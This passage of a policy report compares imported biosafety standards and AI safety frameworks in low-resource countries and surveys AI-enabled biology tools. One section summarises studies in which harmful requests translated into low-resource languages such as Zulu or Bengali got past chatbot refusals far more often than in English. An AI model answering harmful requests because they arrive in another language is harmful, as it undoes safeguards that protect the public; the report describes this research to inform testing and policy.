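Some donated laboratories have lasted. The United States paid for a national reference laboratory in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and handed it to the Kazakh government in 2017. In 2020 it became the first laboratory in Central Asia to be accredited under an international standard for managing biological risk, and scientists used it for vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the laboratory's users helped write the account of it by Yeh and colleagues. Kazakhstan also has oil revenue that most recipients of such laboratories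 lack.

A tuberculosis laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda may be a more useful example. According to *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory*, the original funders supported it for one more year after their studies ended, and the university then struggled to service the ventilation and pay temporary staff. Good reports from international auditors helped attract new research groups. The laboratory calculated the cost of each test and now uses testing fees to support salaries and maintenance. This works only with enough paying customers, which a rural hospital testing poor patients may not have.

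### The case against fixed levels

Better funding would help a laboratory meet the standard, but some critics think the standard is often the wrong one. High-containment laboratories in rich countries mostly study pathogens that do not occur naturally nearby, so an escape could start an outbreak. In a country where the disease is already common, patients bring the same pathogen into the hospital every week in their blood or sputum.

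Thomas Ksiazek, who has worked in everything from rudimentary field laboratories to advanced research centres, told the National Academies workshop that he saw no point in using a BSL-4 laboratory to keep a virus out of the environment if infectious patients were 20 paces away. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, American scientists set up a field laboratory in Bo, Sierra Leone, that met neither BSL-3 nor BSL-4 standards. It processed more than 12,000 samples from across the country. If every sample had needed a BSL-4 laboratory, doctors would have waited longer to learn which patients had Ebola, and those patients could have infected others in the meantime.

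The number of samples measures the laboratory's usefulness, not its safety. Ksiazek distinguished between the risk to the worker and the risk to the environment, and only the second falls when a disease is already widespread. A technician in Bo who breathes in Ebola virus is in as much danger as one in Atlanta, and probably more if treatment is harder to get. So his argument may justify doing without the airtight building, but not without gloves, training or a safe way to inactivate the virus.

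It also applies better to diagnosis than to research. Ksiazek said basic diagnostic laboratories usually inactivate the samples they receive and do not grow or store large amounts of the pathogen. Growing a virus in bulk creates a hazard the surrounding community did not already face, and a stored collection can be stolen.

Countries can instead send samples to a better laboratory abroad. Ksiazek thought that a country could meet its international health obligations by arranging access to a BSL-3 laboratory elsewhere, but he also said that permits to move pathogens across borders had become almost impossible to get. In 2015 FedEx stopped carrying research samples of the most tightly regulated agents through its regular service, after an American army laboratory mistakenly sent out live anthrax.

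*Biosafety and Biosecurity: A Relative Risk-Based Framework* (Dickmann, Sheeley and Lightfoot, 2015), by researchers at the London policy institute Chatham House, calls the export of costly high-containment buildings and standards "not sustainable". It proposes starting instead from an agreed outcome, such as keeping a pathogen behind a barrier, and letting each laboratory choose how to achieve it with the staff, services and infrastructure it has. The paper describes the framework, which came out of meetings of 17 and 23 experts, as a draft that needs testing.

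Some laboratories already adapt their design in this way. Seven of the 13 in the African survey were "dry", meaning they had no water supply inside the containment area. Staff wash their hands nearby, and the laboratory needs no system for treating wastewater from a sink. This removes a maintenance cost and a route by which pathogens could escape.

### WHO's move to risk assessment

WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual has strongly influenced national rules since 1983. Its fourth edition, published in 2020, moved away from fixed levels towards local risk assessment. Kazunobu Kojima, the WHO scientist who led the work, explained the plan at the National Academies workshop while the revision was still under way.

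Under Kojima's plan, a laboratory would consider how bad an infection would be and how likely the work is to cause one. Severity depends on the pathogen and the place, including how easily the disease spreads, whether treatment is available and whether local people have any immunity. Likelihood depends on the procedure. Spraying, using needles or growing large volumes makes exposure more likely, while staining slides or running most genetic tests makes it less likely.

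The laboratory would then choose its precautions. Most work would need only core requirements, such as trained staff and good technique. Some would need heightened measures, such as a safety cabinet, extra protective equipment or a separate room. Very little would need the strictest containment. One example is work on smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. The aim was to avoid building more containment than the work required.

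WHO's guidance for tuberculosis laboratories had already set precautions by procedure, because the hazard changes as a sample moves through the laboratory. Tuberculosis is a good test of this approach because the bacterium spreads through the air and can kill, so a rule based only on the pathogen would require a BSL-3 laboratory for all the work.

1. A technician smears sputum on a slide and stains it. This produces few airborne droplets, so a well-ventilated bench and good technique are normally enough.
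2. If the patient's sample needs culturing, the technician shakes and spins it to concentrate the bacteria. This can produce an aerosol, so it calls for a safety cabinet.
3. Once the bacteria have grown, someone may test them for drug resistance. The culture contains far more live bacteria than the original sample, so this work needs a containment laboratory.

A district clinic can diagnose many patients with a microscope and send the samples that need culturing to a reference laboratory. If the country required BSL-3 for anything involving tuberculosis, the clinic would have to stop testing or break the rule, and in either case its patients would still be coughing in the waiting room.

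For COVID-19, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) similarly allowed routine testing of patients' samples at BSL-2 but recommended at least BSL-3 for growing the virus, according to Yeh and colleagues. Even the lower requirement was hard to meet quickly in WHO's South-East Asia region, where *Assessment of public health laboratory preparedness and response* found that the need for safety cabinets, and the time it took to certify them, delayed the expansion of testing.

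### Checklists or judgement?

Risk assessment replaces some expensive equipment with expert judgement, which may be just as scarce. Dickmann and colleagues admit that their own framework "requires thinking" and cannot be used as a checklist. The assessor has to decide whether the laboratory needs a safety cabinet, not just check whether it has one, and that requires understanding the pathogen, the procedure, the room and the staff.

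When COVID-19 work filled the BSL-3 rooms at MRIGlobal, a well-staffed research organisation in Kansas City, the organisation did a risk assessment and moved work with low concentrations of virus into a BSL-2 room. Staff there wore respirators, taped their gloves to their gowns and followed a set order for removing their equipment. MRIGlobal also has a biosafety officer and a committee that review new projects before they start. The extra precautions cost less than a new BSL-3 laboratory, but choosing them required someone with the expertise to judge which would be enough.

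In the African survey, ten of the 13 laboratories had written risk assessments, and two more were preparing them. In five of the ten, only a laboratory scientist, the lead researcher or the laboratory's management approved the assessment, and no regulator approved any of them. The people who decided whether a precaution was necessary may therefore also have had to find the money for it. These were national reference laboratories, so smaller ones probably have even less independent review.

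Risk assessment is harder to enforce than a fixed standard. A manager who cannot afford a biosafety cabinet can write that the risk is acceptable, and an inspector needs enough expertise to dispute that judgement, whereas under a fixed standard the inspector can cite the rule that requires the cabinet. Garbuglia and colleagues report that of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety rules or mandatory training. Most of these countries may have no inspector to review the manager's assessment.

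Garbuglia and colleagues want more standardised training, buildings and procedures, and suggest that an independent international body audit high-containment laboratories. An outside auditor could catch a laboratory that excuses its own weaknesses, but if it applied one detailed list, it could also bring back the requirements that WHO was trying to relax. Even these reviewers agree that a pathogen's risk group should not automatically determine the containment level.

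Some requirements need less judgement than others. *Best Practices of Blood Cultures in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* recommends a risk analysis before a laboratory installs a safety cabinet for blood cultures, because dust, power cuts and poor maintenance may make the cabinet unreliable. It also lists simple precautions, such as wearing gloves and eye protection and never sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth. The last of these needs no local judgement, so a national rule can safely require it everywhere.

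The tuberculosis guidance suggests that experts can assess common procedures once and turn their conclusions into short instructions, leaving local staff to judge only unusual work and local conditions. A clinic then gets a checklist suited to its work, even if nobody there could have written one.

There is little direct evidence on whether risk assessment has made laboratories safer or less safe. Maehira and Spencer (2019), in *Harmonization of Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards for High-Containment Facilities*, searched for studies comparing how poorer and richer countries manage high-containment laboratories and found none. Their search predates the fourth edition. Inspectors in Lishui, China, found that 61 of 73 institutions with BSL-2 laboratories met the requirement for risk assessment, a better result than for system documents. This shows that many ordinary institutions can produce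 an acceptable assessment, but not that they chose the right precautions.

The old biosafety levels are also still in use. The review by Garbuglia and colleagues, published six years after the new WHO manual, sorts the world's laboratories into BSL-3 and BSL-4, and the American manual uses all four levels. A laboratory may therefore have to assess its own risks for WHO and also meet a fixed level for a donor or its government.

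### Testing the basic precautions

A sound risk assessment needs evidence about which precautions work. Kojima cites Canadian figures for 2016 in which failure to follow procedures accounted for 72 per cent of accidental exposures and equipment failure for 17 per cent. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, in which procedural errors accounted for 69 per cent. Both findings support spending on training before expensive engineering.

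Equipment probably causes few accidents in Canada partly because Canadian laboratories maintain it, so it could cause a larger share where half the biosafety cabinets fail their tests. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* also notes that the cause of an infection is often unknown. Workers can report a needle injury they remember, but they may never know that they breathed in bacteria from a leaking cabinet.

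Experiments can fill some of this gap. In *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors*, Parks, Hookway, Kojima and colleagues (2022) tested whether simpler cabinets might protect workers more reliably where nobody can certify complex ones. They compared two Class II cabinets with two simpler designs. One was a Class I cabinet, which draws air inwards but does not blow clean air over the sample. The other was a ventilated box for staining tuberculosis slides, which they built from simple materials with hand tools.

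The researchers released a fine mist of potassium iodide inside each cabinet and collected any droplets that escaped. They calculated protection by dividing 6.2 million by the number of droplets collected. A cabinet passed if it scored at least 100,000, which allows up to 62 droplets. They then lowered the airflow to imitate poor maintenance and repeated the test while someone walked past, opened a nearby fridge or ran a desk fan.

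In still conditions, every cabinet passed at an airflow of about 0.4 metres per second or more, but the disturbances produced different results. One Class II cabinet failed whenever someone walked past, even at its specified airflow, while the other passed every test. The Class I cabinet and the home-made box lost protection more gradually as their airflow fell. The box did well at its higher airflows when someone walked past, but narrowly failed the fridge test even at its best.

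The study covered only four cabinets, and one of the complex ones performed best. A buyer who knew which model to choose might therefore do better with a Class II cabinet, at least while it was new. But the simpler designs are easier to build and maintain, and easier to check because a user can measure the inward airflow with a small handheld instrument. They suit work such as staining slides, but not work in which room air could contaminate the sample.

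Simpler cabinets require less expertise, but laboratories still have to check the airflow and pay for new filters. In the survey by Lasley and colleagues, African veterinary laboratories reported that 57 per cent of their Class I cabinets, the simpler design, were not properly maintained, compared with 41 per cent of the most common type of Class II cabinet.

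## What do AI safety frameworks assume, and where are those assumptions missing?

An AI safety framework may depend on control over the hazard, which an institution cannot get by hiring staff. A university that subscribes to a foreign AI model has little more than access to it. The company that built the model decides which requests it will refuse, when a new version will replace it and who may examine it closely. By contrast, a laboratory that adopts a foreign containment standard owns its safety cabinet and can pay an engineer to test it.

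### Three frameworks and one imported model

Under a frontier safety policy such as Anthropic's, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, for example giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Its staff test new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, or the staff cannot rule that out, the developer better protects the model against theft, adds filters that block dangerous answers, or delays the release.

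A health ministry that uses the model over the internet can do none of this. It sees only the answers, so it cannot tell whether a refusal means the model lacks dangerous knowledge or a filter is hiding that knowledge. It cannot retrain the model or delay its release either, so copying the policy word for word would commit the ministry to steps it cannot take. A model with open weights, which anyone can download, would give the ministry more control, because its staff could study the model, modify it and keep the same version for years. But they would need specialist skills and computing power, and they could not recall copies other people had downloaded.

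The ministry can still decide who gets an account, ban some uses, keep records and stop using a model that performs badly. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is a better guide to this work. Its four parts are assigning responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), describing the system and the people it could harm ("map"), testing how serious the risks are ("measure") and acting on the results ("manage").

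Measuring an AI system's risks is harder than assigning responsibility for it or identifying its users. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In some African languages, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken uses a phrase that literally means she has "thrown away water", and an AI system could miss the emergency. A hospital in Malawi that wanted to use a chatbot to answer such messages could appoint a responsible doctor and list pregnant women as users in an afternoon. But to measure the risk, someone would have to collect real messages, have midwives mark the emergencies and count how many the chatbot misses.

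The person running the test also needs to know some statistics. If the chatbot misses one emergency in 20, a test with 20 emergencies has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. With 100 emergencies, the chance falls below 1 per cent. A hospital without anyone who knows this could run the small test, record a perfect score and put the chatbot into service. NIST's framework acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges from large ones and that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily low, but it cannot supply the midwives or the statistician needed for the test.

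The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and many of its duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams, screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The supplier must manage the risks, check the training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the supplier must show that it complies, in some cases to an outside auditor. Technical standards turn phrases like "an appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements an engineer can test, and national regulators can order an unsafe system off the market.

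*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework for classifying AI risks in India, points out that the EU AI Act relies on strong regulators, well-resourced companies and consistent capacity across member states. In India, many AI systems run in public agencies with little capacity and serve people who speak many languages. *ASTRA* still presents the Act as a useful model in one respect, because it treats safety as a duty throughout a system's life rather than a one-time certification.

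| Framework | What it needs | What a ministry using an imported model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety policy | Control of the model and its release, an evaluation team | Restrict its own staff's use, or stop using the model |
| NIST framework | Staff who can measure risks, managers who act on the results | All four parts, if it has people who can design and run tests |
| EU AI Act | Regulators, auditors, technical standards, suppliers that keep records | Ask for the supplier's documents, if the law allows and someone can assess them |

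The EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A country that copied the whole Act might gain some protection for job applicants and borrowers, but little for its research laboratories.

All three frameworks also depend on institutions outside the organisation that adopts them. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, an opinion piece by Liz Orembo (2026), lists several of these, including working courts, data-protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Orembo is a Kenyan policy researcher who sits on the technical committee for the country's AI policy. A company's transparency report protects people only if someone reads it and can make the company change, which may not happen without such institutions. Orembo offers no measurements to support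 this argument, but a biosafety committee's annual report can become meaningless for the same reason.

### Europe's delay

The EU has had trouble meeting the Act's requirements too. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

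When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to name the authorities and auditors the Act requires. These may not be the only reasons, since companies had lobbied for more time and the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of digital regulation. Even so, one of the world's richest groups of countries did not have the necessary institutions ready two years after the Act became law.

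This supports Namdeo's view that a rule needs institutions to support it, but not the idea that rich countries already have them. Europe's advantage was that its officials could see what was missing and change the timetable. A country that had copied the original dates would have had to spot the problem in its own system and find parliamentary time to fix it.

### How far the European model has spread

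Several countries have borrowed the EU AI Act's central idea of sorting AI systems by risk and regulating the riskier ones more strictly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. The science ministry enforces it, but has promised at least a year without fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

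In December 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law that also sorts systems by risk. The law took effect in March 2026, and the science and technology ministry leads its enforcement. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Under the Senate's version, the data-protection authority would coordinate a group of existing regulators, so Brazil would not have to create an entirely new body.

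None of these laws copies the whole European Act, and South Korea has expertise of its own. It has large AI companies and has had a safety institute since November 2024, according to Sengupta's (2026) briefing for the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. Its officials can ask that institute whether a company's test results make sense, while officials in a country with a similar law but no such institute have to take the company's word or find an expert elsewhere.

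Sengupta also cites research showing that nearly two thirds of more than 470 AI governance documents came from Europe, the United States and China. Countries in Africa and Latin America that want a model will therefore mostly find texts written for other institutions.

### The precedent of data protection

Data protection has a longer record. Graham Greenleaf, a legal scholar who has counted data privacy laws for many years, listed 162 countries with such a law in early 2023. Many of these laws contain European features, such as a person's right to see and correct their data and an independent enforcement authority.

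The number of authorities with enough money and staff to do the work is much harder to establish. One strict test is whether the European Commission has declared that a country outside the EU protects data adequately, which allows companies to send personal data there freely. In making that decision, the Commission has to consider whether the country has an independent authority that functions effectively. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 15 countries and territories. This figure must leave out many working authorities, because the Commission has assessed only some countries and also considers other matters, such as intelligence services' access to data.

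Even where a regulator eventually works, enforcement can begin years after the law passes. South Africa enacted its data-protection law in 2013, but its regulator could not enforce most of it until July 2021. India passed its law in August 2023 but did not publish the detailed rules until November 2025, and most of the duties on companies start in May 2027.

A borrowed law can eventually be useful, as it was in Kenya. The country passed a European-style data protection law in 2019 and appointed a data commissioner a year later. In May 2023 the commissioner's office told Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises, to stop collecting the data. The project carried on until August, when the government suspended it, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the data. The commissioner's office could not stop the project alone, but without the law it would have had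 no grounds to tell the project to stop. The case also depended on a court willing to rule against the company, one of the institutions on Orembo's list.

### Who can test a model?

AI safety institutes are government-linked bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's institute, AISI, lists the members of the institutes' international network as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member from the global south, as its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in New Delhi.

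India is not on the list. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but in December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

According to Orembo, the institutes' access to models depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies, so membership does not give a country the right to inspect one. Digital Watch reports Thigo's view that AI's real global north is only two countries and a handful of companies, which would put most of Europe among the countries that rely on others. But a French or British tester invited by a developer can still learn more than an uninvited Ghanaian official.

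Countries outside the network can use some of its work. In 2026 it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, compare results and measure a model's full capabilities. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with little time, money or expertise. It recommends that they first ask which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with simple tests and go further only if those find something.

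The results are harder to share than the methods. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological and chemical weapons. Withholding these questions is sensible because they could help an attacker, but it also means that countries outside the network are least able to check the tests for some of the gravest risks.

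How much this matters depends on the risk. Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from where and how it is used. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a test in London is useful to people in Nairobi, but testing a credit-scoring system in London cannot show whether it will reject street traders who have no payslips. Orembo cites a report by a UN scientific panel on AI, which found that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource environments and gave the example of systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

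A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai, Javanese and Bengali, and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Harmful answers were about three times as common in the languages with the least text online, such as Bengali and Javanese, as in those with the most, such as Chinese and Vietnamese. The researchers machine-translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 grade them, so translation errors may have affected some scores.

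In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach tried 520 harmful requests in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. An attacker could do this with a free translation service, without knowing any of the four languages.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages do not describe the current ones. But the experiments weaken the idea that countries outside the network need only test for local fairness and usefulness while the institutes handle catastrophic misuse. A gap in a model's Zulu safeguards also endangers people in London, and Zulu speakers are best placed to find it.

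There are far more languages than testers can cover. At the summit, Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane was working on 50. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, said that developers test most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages. The leading developers had just made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests. But Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, told the same session that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

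### India's guidelines and its safety institute

India initially chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of passing a general AI law like the EU's. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, from a committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recommended this approach for the time being. They also proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries, a committee of experts, a national database of AI incidents and a central role for the safety institute.

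The policy soon began to change. By April 2026 the government had formed an AI Governance and Economic Group, which planned to press for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). On 8 October the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a draft paper on regulation within 30 days, with industry playing a key role (Business Standard, 2026, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). A short delay does not prove weak capacity, especially as the EU's delay was much longer.

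The safety institute, which the government announced on 30 January 2025, has taken longer. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities, research institutes and companies take on projects for a small centre. In July 2026 a minister still described the institute as "being established" in an answer to parliament, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). In October the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow once the institute had been formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

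Sengupta's briefing lists the institute as established in January 2025. Anyone counting safety institutes from such a list would have included India's at least 20 months too early. This is not quite isomorphic mimicry, because the projects exist without the formal organisation. The design may suit India well, since it puts the work in institutions that already have experts.

It is less clear that the projects cover Namdeo's concerns. In December 2024 the government named eight themes in an answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). They include bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions and auditing algorithms. None is directly about dangerous abilities, although developers could use one, machine unlearning, to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The later projects may have wider aims.

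Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of test questions, which is a basic tool for testing. This is one professor's judgement. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

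### ASTRA and the Global South network

Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Ashoka University in India, began their ASTRA framework with examples of harm instead of a foreign list of risks. They collected cases from research and news reports, kept those that came from a flaw in an AI system's design, and grouped similar ones together. In practice, they count a harm as an AI safety risk if a new version of the system could reduce it. The framework, published in February 2026, has 37 classes of risk.

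People writing safety frameworks in Brussels or Washington could easily miss some of these failures. A credit model trained on the finances of salaried city workers may treat a farmer's seasonal income as a warning sign. Another may reproduce caste discrimination because it was trained on the credit histories of upper-caste borrowers. An internet outage may stop a school's facial-recognition attendance system from sending its records, so the central database marks the school as closed. Some government tablets run a version of Android too old for the learning app that pupils are supposed to use.

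ASTRA is still an early version and covers only education and lending. It gives no probabilities, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which of the 37 risks to deal with first. Aggarwal and colleagues say they tied each class to a concrete event, but several entries read like imagined scenarios, such as one in which foreign hackers pose as a data vendor to corrupt a lender's records.

ASTRA also excludes catastrophic risks as speculative in India's present circumstances. Yet one of its classes covers dangerous capabilities, and its example is a model that gives non-experts instructions for making harmful biological compounds. A biosecurity official could not rely on the framework for that hazard. Focusing on Indian public services helped its designers find risks that others had missed, but also led them to set aside some that matter everywhere.

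Even a better list of risks needs people who can act on it. A school district with no technical staff can't audit a tutoring app for the 37 Indian risks any more than it can for a list from abroad. Aggarwal and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that a framework requiring expensive, highly specialised audits could hold back start-ups and public agencies. They plan to add templates for auditors and to let people report incidents by WhatsApp voice note, which would be much easier for villagers than filling in a written form.

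The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched on 20 February 2026, tries to pool scarce expertise across countries. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations could find risks that laboratory tests miss.

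The network announced five projects for its first year, covering multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, public purchasing guidelines, evaluation methods and AI tools for health workers. The purchasing guidelines could be especially useful to a ministry that has no control over a model but can refuse to buy one that has not passed a test in the local language. A large buyer may persuade the supplier to run the test, but a small one may have to go without the product.

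By May 2026 the network had made a submission to the UN's talks on AI governance, asking for independent evaluation and for safety tests that suit local conditions. It had also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with a first edition due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). Ravindran, whose centre co-founded the network, warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. Otherwise, the same few experts could spend their time in every network's meetings.

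| Response | Announced | Progress | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI guidelines | November 2025 | A governance group by April 2026 | The paper on regulation, late in December 2026 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | 13 projects by October 2026 | Formal constitution of the institute |
| ASTRA | February 2026 | 37 classes of risk, two sectors | Probabilities and other sectors |
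| Global South network | February 2026 | A UN submission and plans for a report by May 2026 | The report's first edition |

These efforts are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm, but they show that writing frameworks locally does not produce working institutions any faster in AI than it did in biosafety.

### The case for copying

Copying the EU's AI Act may still be the best choice for some countries. The Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. An Indian company that sells exam-marking software to German schools will therefore have to prepare the European documents. If Indian law required the same documents, the company could use one set for both markets. Different Indian rules might require a second set without protecting anyone better.

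A common rule can also strengthen a small country's position. If Malawi alone demanded a special safety report, a large developer might ignore the request or withdraw its product. Sending Malawi the file it had already prepared for Europe would take the developer almost no extra work. The Malawian regulator could also ask European colleagues what they had found.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety measures in developing countries build public trust, attract foreign investment and give a country a stronger voice in international negotiations. One of their examples is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which they say spread partly because people trusted its security and the institutions behind it.

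M-PESA's customers could see whether their money arrived, so the example supports working safeguards more than copied laws. Wiaterek and colleagues also think general global frameworks often miss local risks. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines as a warning about importing technology without considering local engineering capacity and environmental hazards. The plant cost more than $2 billion and never produced power.

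A foreign framework can also save a country from having to write its own from scratch. Aggarwal and colleagues took some of ASTRA's terminology from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 risks, although they criticise it as largely Western. They kept what was useful and added caste, language and poor connectivity, but they could do so because they understood both the foreign scheme and the local conditions.

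Copying therefore benefits an exporter as soon as the documents match, but it benefits a patient or borrower only if someone in their own country can read those documents, notice that the accuracy tests covered German and French but not Chichewa, and keep the system out of use until somebody has tested it properly.

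## What changes when AI tools enter biology laboratories?

A hypothetical biochemist at a small college wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. She downloads a free biodesign tool, gives it the structure of a known enzyme and asks for versions that work at 15 degrees. Within a day she has 2,000. She orders DNA for the 20 most promising from a commercial supplier, and three weeks later puts it into harmless bacteria to see which enzymes work. The college's biosafety committee learns about the project from a form that lists the bacteria and the containment level. The form does not record that software generated the sequences, or what she asked it to improve.

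Her project is harmless, but a dangerous one could reach the committee in the same way.

### Rules that start with a sample

Biosafety rules mostly apply to things an inspector can visit or count, such as rooms, organisms and shipments. According to the Digital Watch transcript, Namdeo told the New Delhi panel that AI had partly separated the ability to engineer proteins and DNA from these physical controls. Some of the risk now arises while the work is still on a computer.

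A computer science department that designs proteins handles no organisms, so under India's 1989 Rules it may have no biosafety committee to consult.

American and British rules have a similar gap. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to AI-designed proteins, and found that none created an enforceable duty before somebody made physical material. The closest American ones cover orders for synthetic DNA and research on particular agents, both of which come after the design. The team wrote the paper at a hackathon without legal review, so its reading of the law is preliminary.

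*Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier* (Sarawagi and Namdeo, 2026) finds that India's data protection law covers health and genetic data but does not deal directly with biodesign. The Indian Council of Medical Research's guidelines on AI in health care do not extend to basic research. The national AI guidelines of November 2025 do treat AI as a technology with security risks, which gives ministries some room to act. Because Namdeo co-wrote the article, it does not independently support what he told the panel. However, Ramakrishnan's *The case for a resounding framework for AI-biotech convergence* also describes a "policy vacuum" in India.

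General AI rules do not easily fill the gap. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that a handful of companies make the leading chatbots, whereas many research groups in many countries make biological tools. Some rules identify risky models by the computing power used to train them, but a small biological model may be riskier than a large one. A chatbot can refuse a request that sounds malicious, but most biological models work with sequences and structures and, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cannot assess the user's intent or refuse a request.

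### The work that still needs a laboratory

Somebody still has to make what an AI tool designs. Namdeo reminded the panel that nobody can modify a virus without proper physical infrastructure, and that governments still have some ways to control that infrastructure. Ramakrishnan adds that the work takes expensive equipment and skills learned mostly through practice, and that a novice may not notice when an AI tool gives a wrong answer.

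Experiments so far suggest that AI helps beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, although those with access got a little further. In a separate study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The chatbots in the laboratory study are now well over a year old, and according to a later analysis, such experiments understate the risk. Still, Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested, although researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

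The computer work is getting easier too. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, chatbots that can operate other software. The agents could manage the first steps of using a biological tool, so users may soon need less training to produce a design with one.

Needing a laboratory can stop an outsider, but not a qualified scientist who already has a bench, a safety cabinet and an account with a DNA supplier, and who does not realise that a design is hazardous. A biosafety committee is much more likely to encounter that scientist than a bioterrorist. If the committee also misses the hazard, the remaining protection is the laboratory's physical containment, which is often in poor repair where money is short.

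### RAND's count of the tools

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created an index to identify which biological tools deserve the most attention. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they built it.

1. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the automation of experiments.
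2. They searched the literature and asked experts, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries.
3. They shortlisted 367 tools that might be among the most advanced, and chose 57 of these to represent a range of tasks and designs.
4. They assessed each of the 57 for abilities that could help someone cause harm, and for how mature and how available it was.
5. They combined the assessments into one score and sorted the tools into three groups.

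| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red (action recommended) | 13 | 23% |
| Amber (consider action case by case) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

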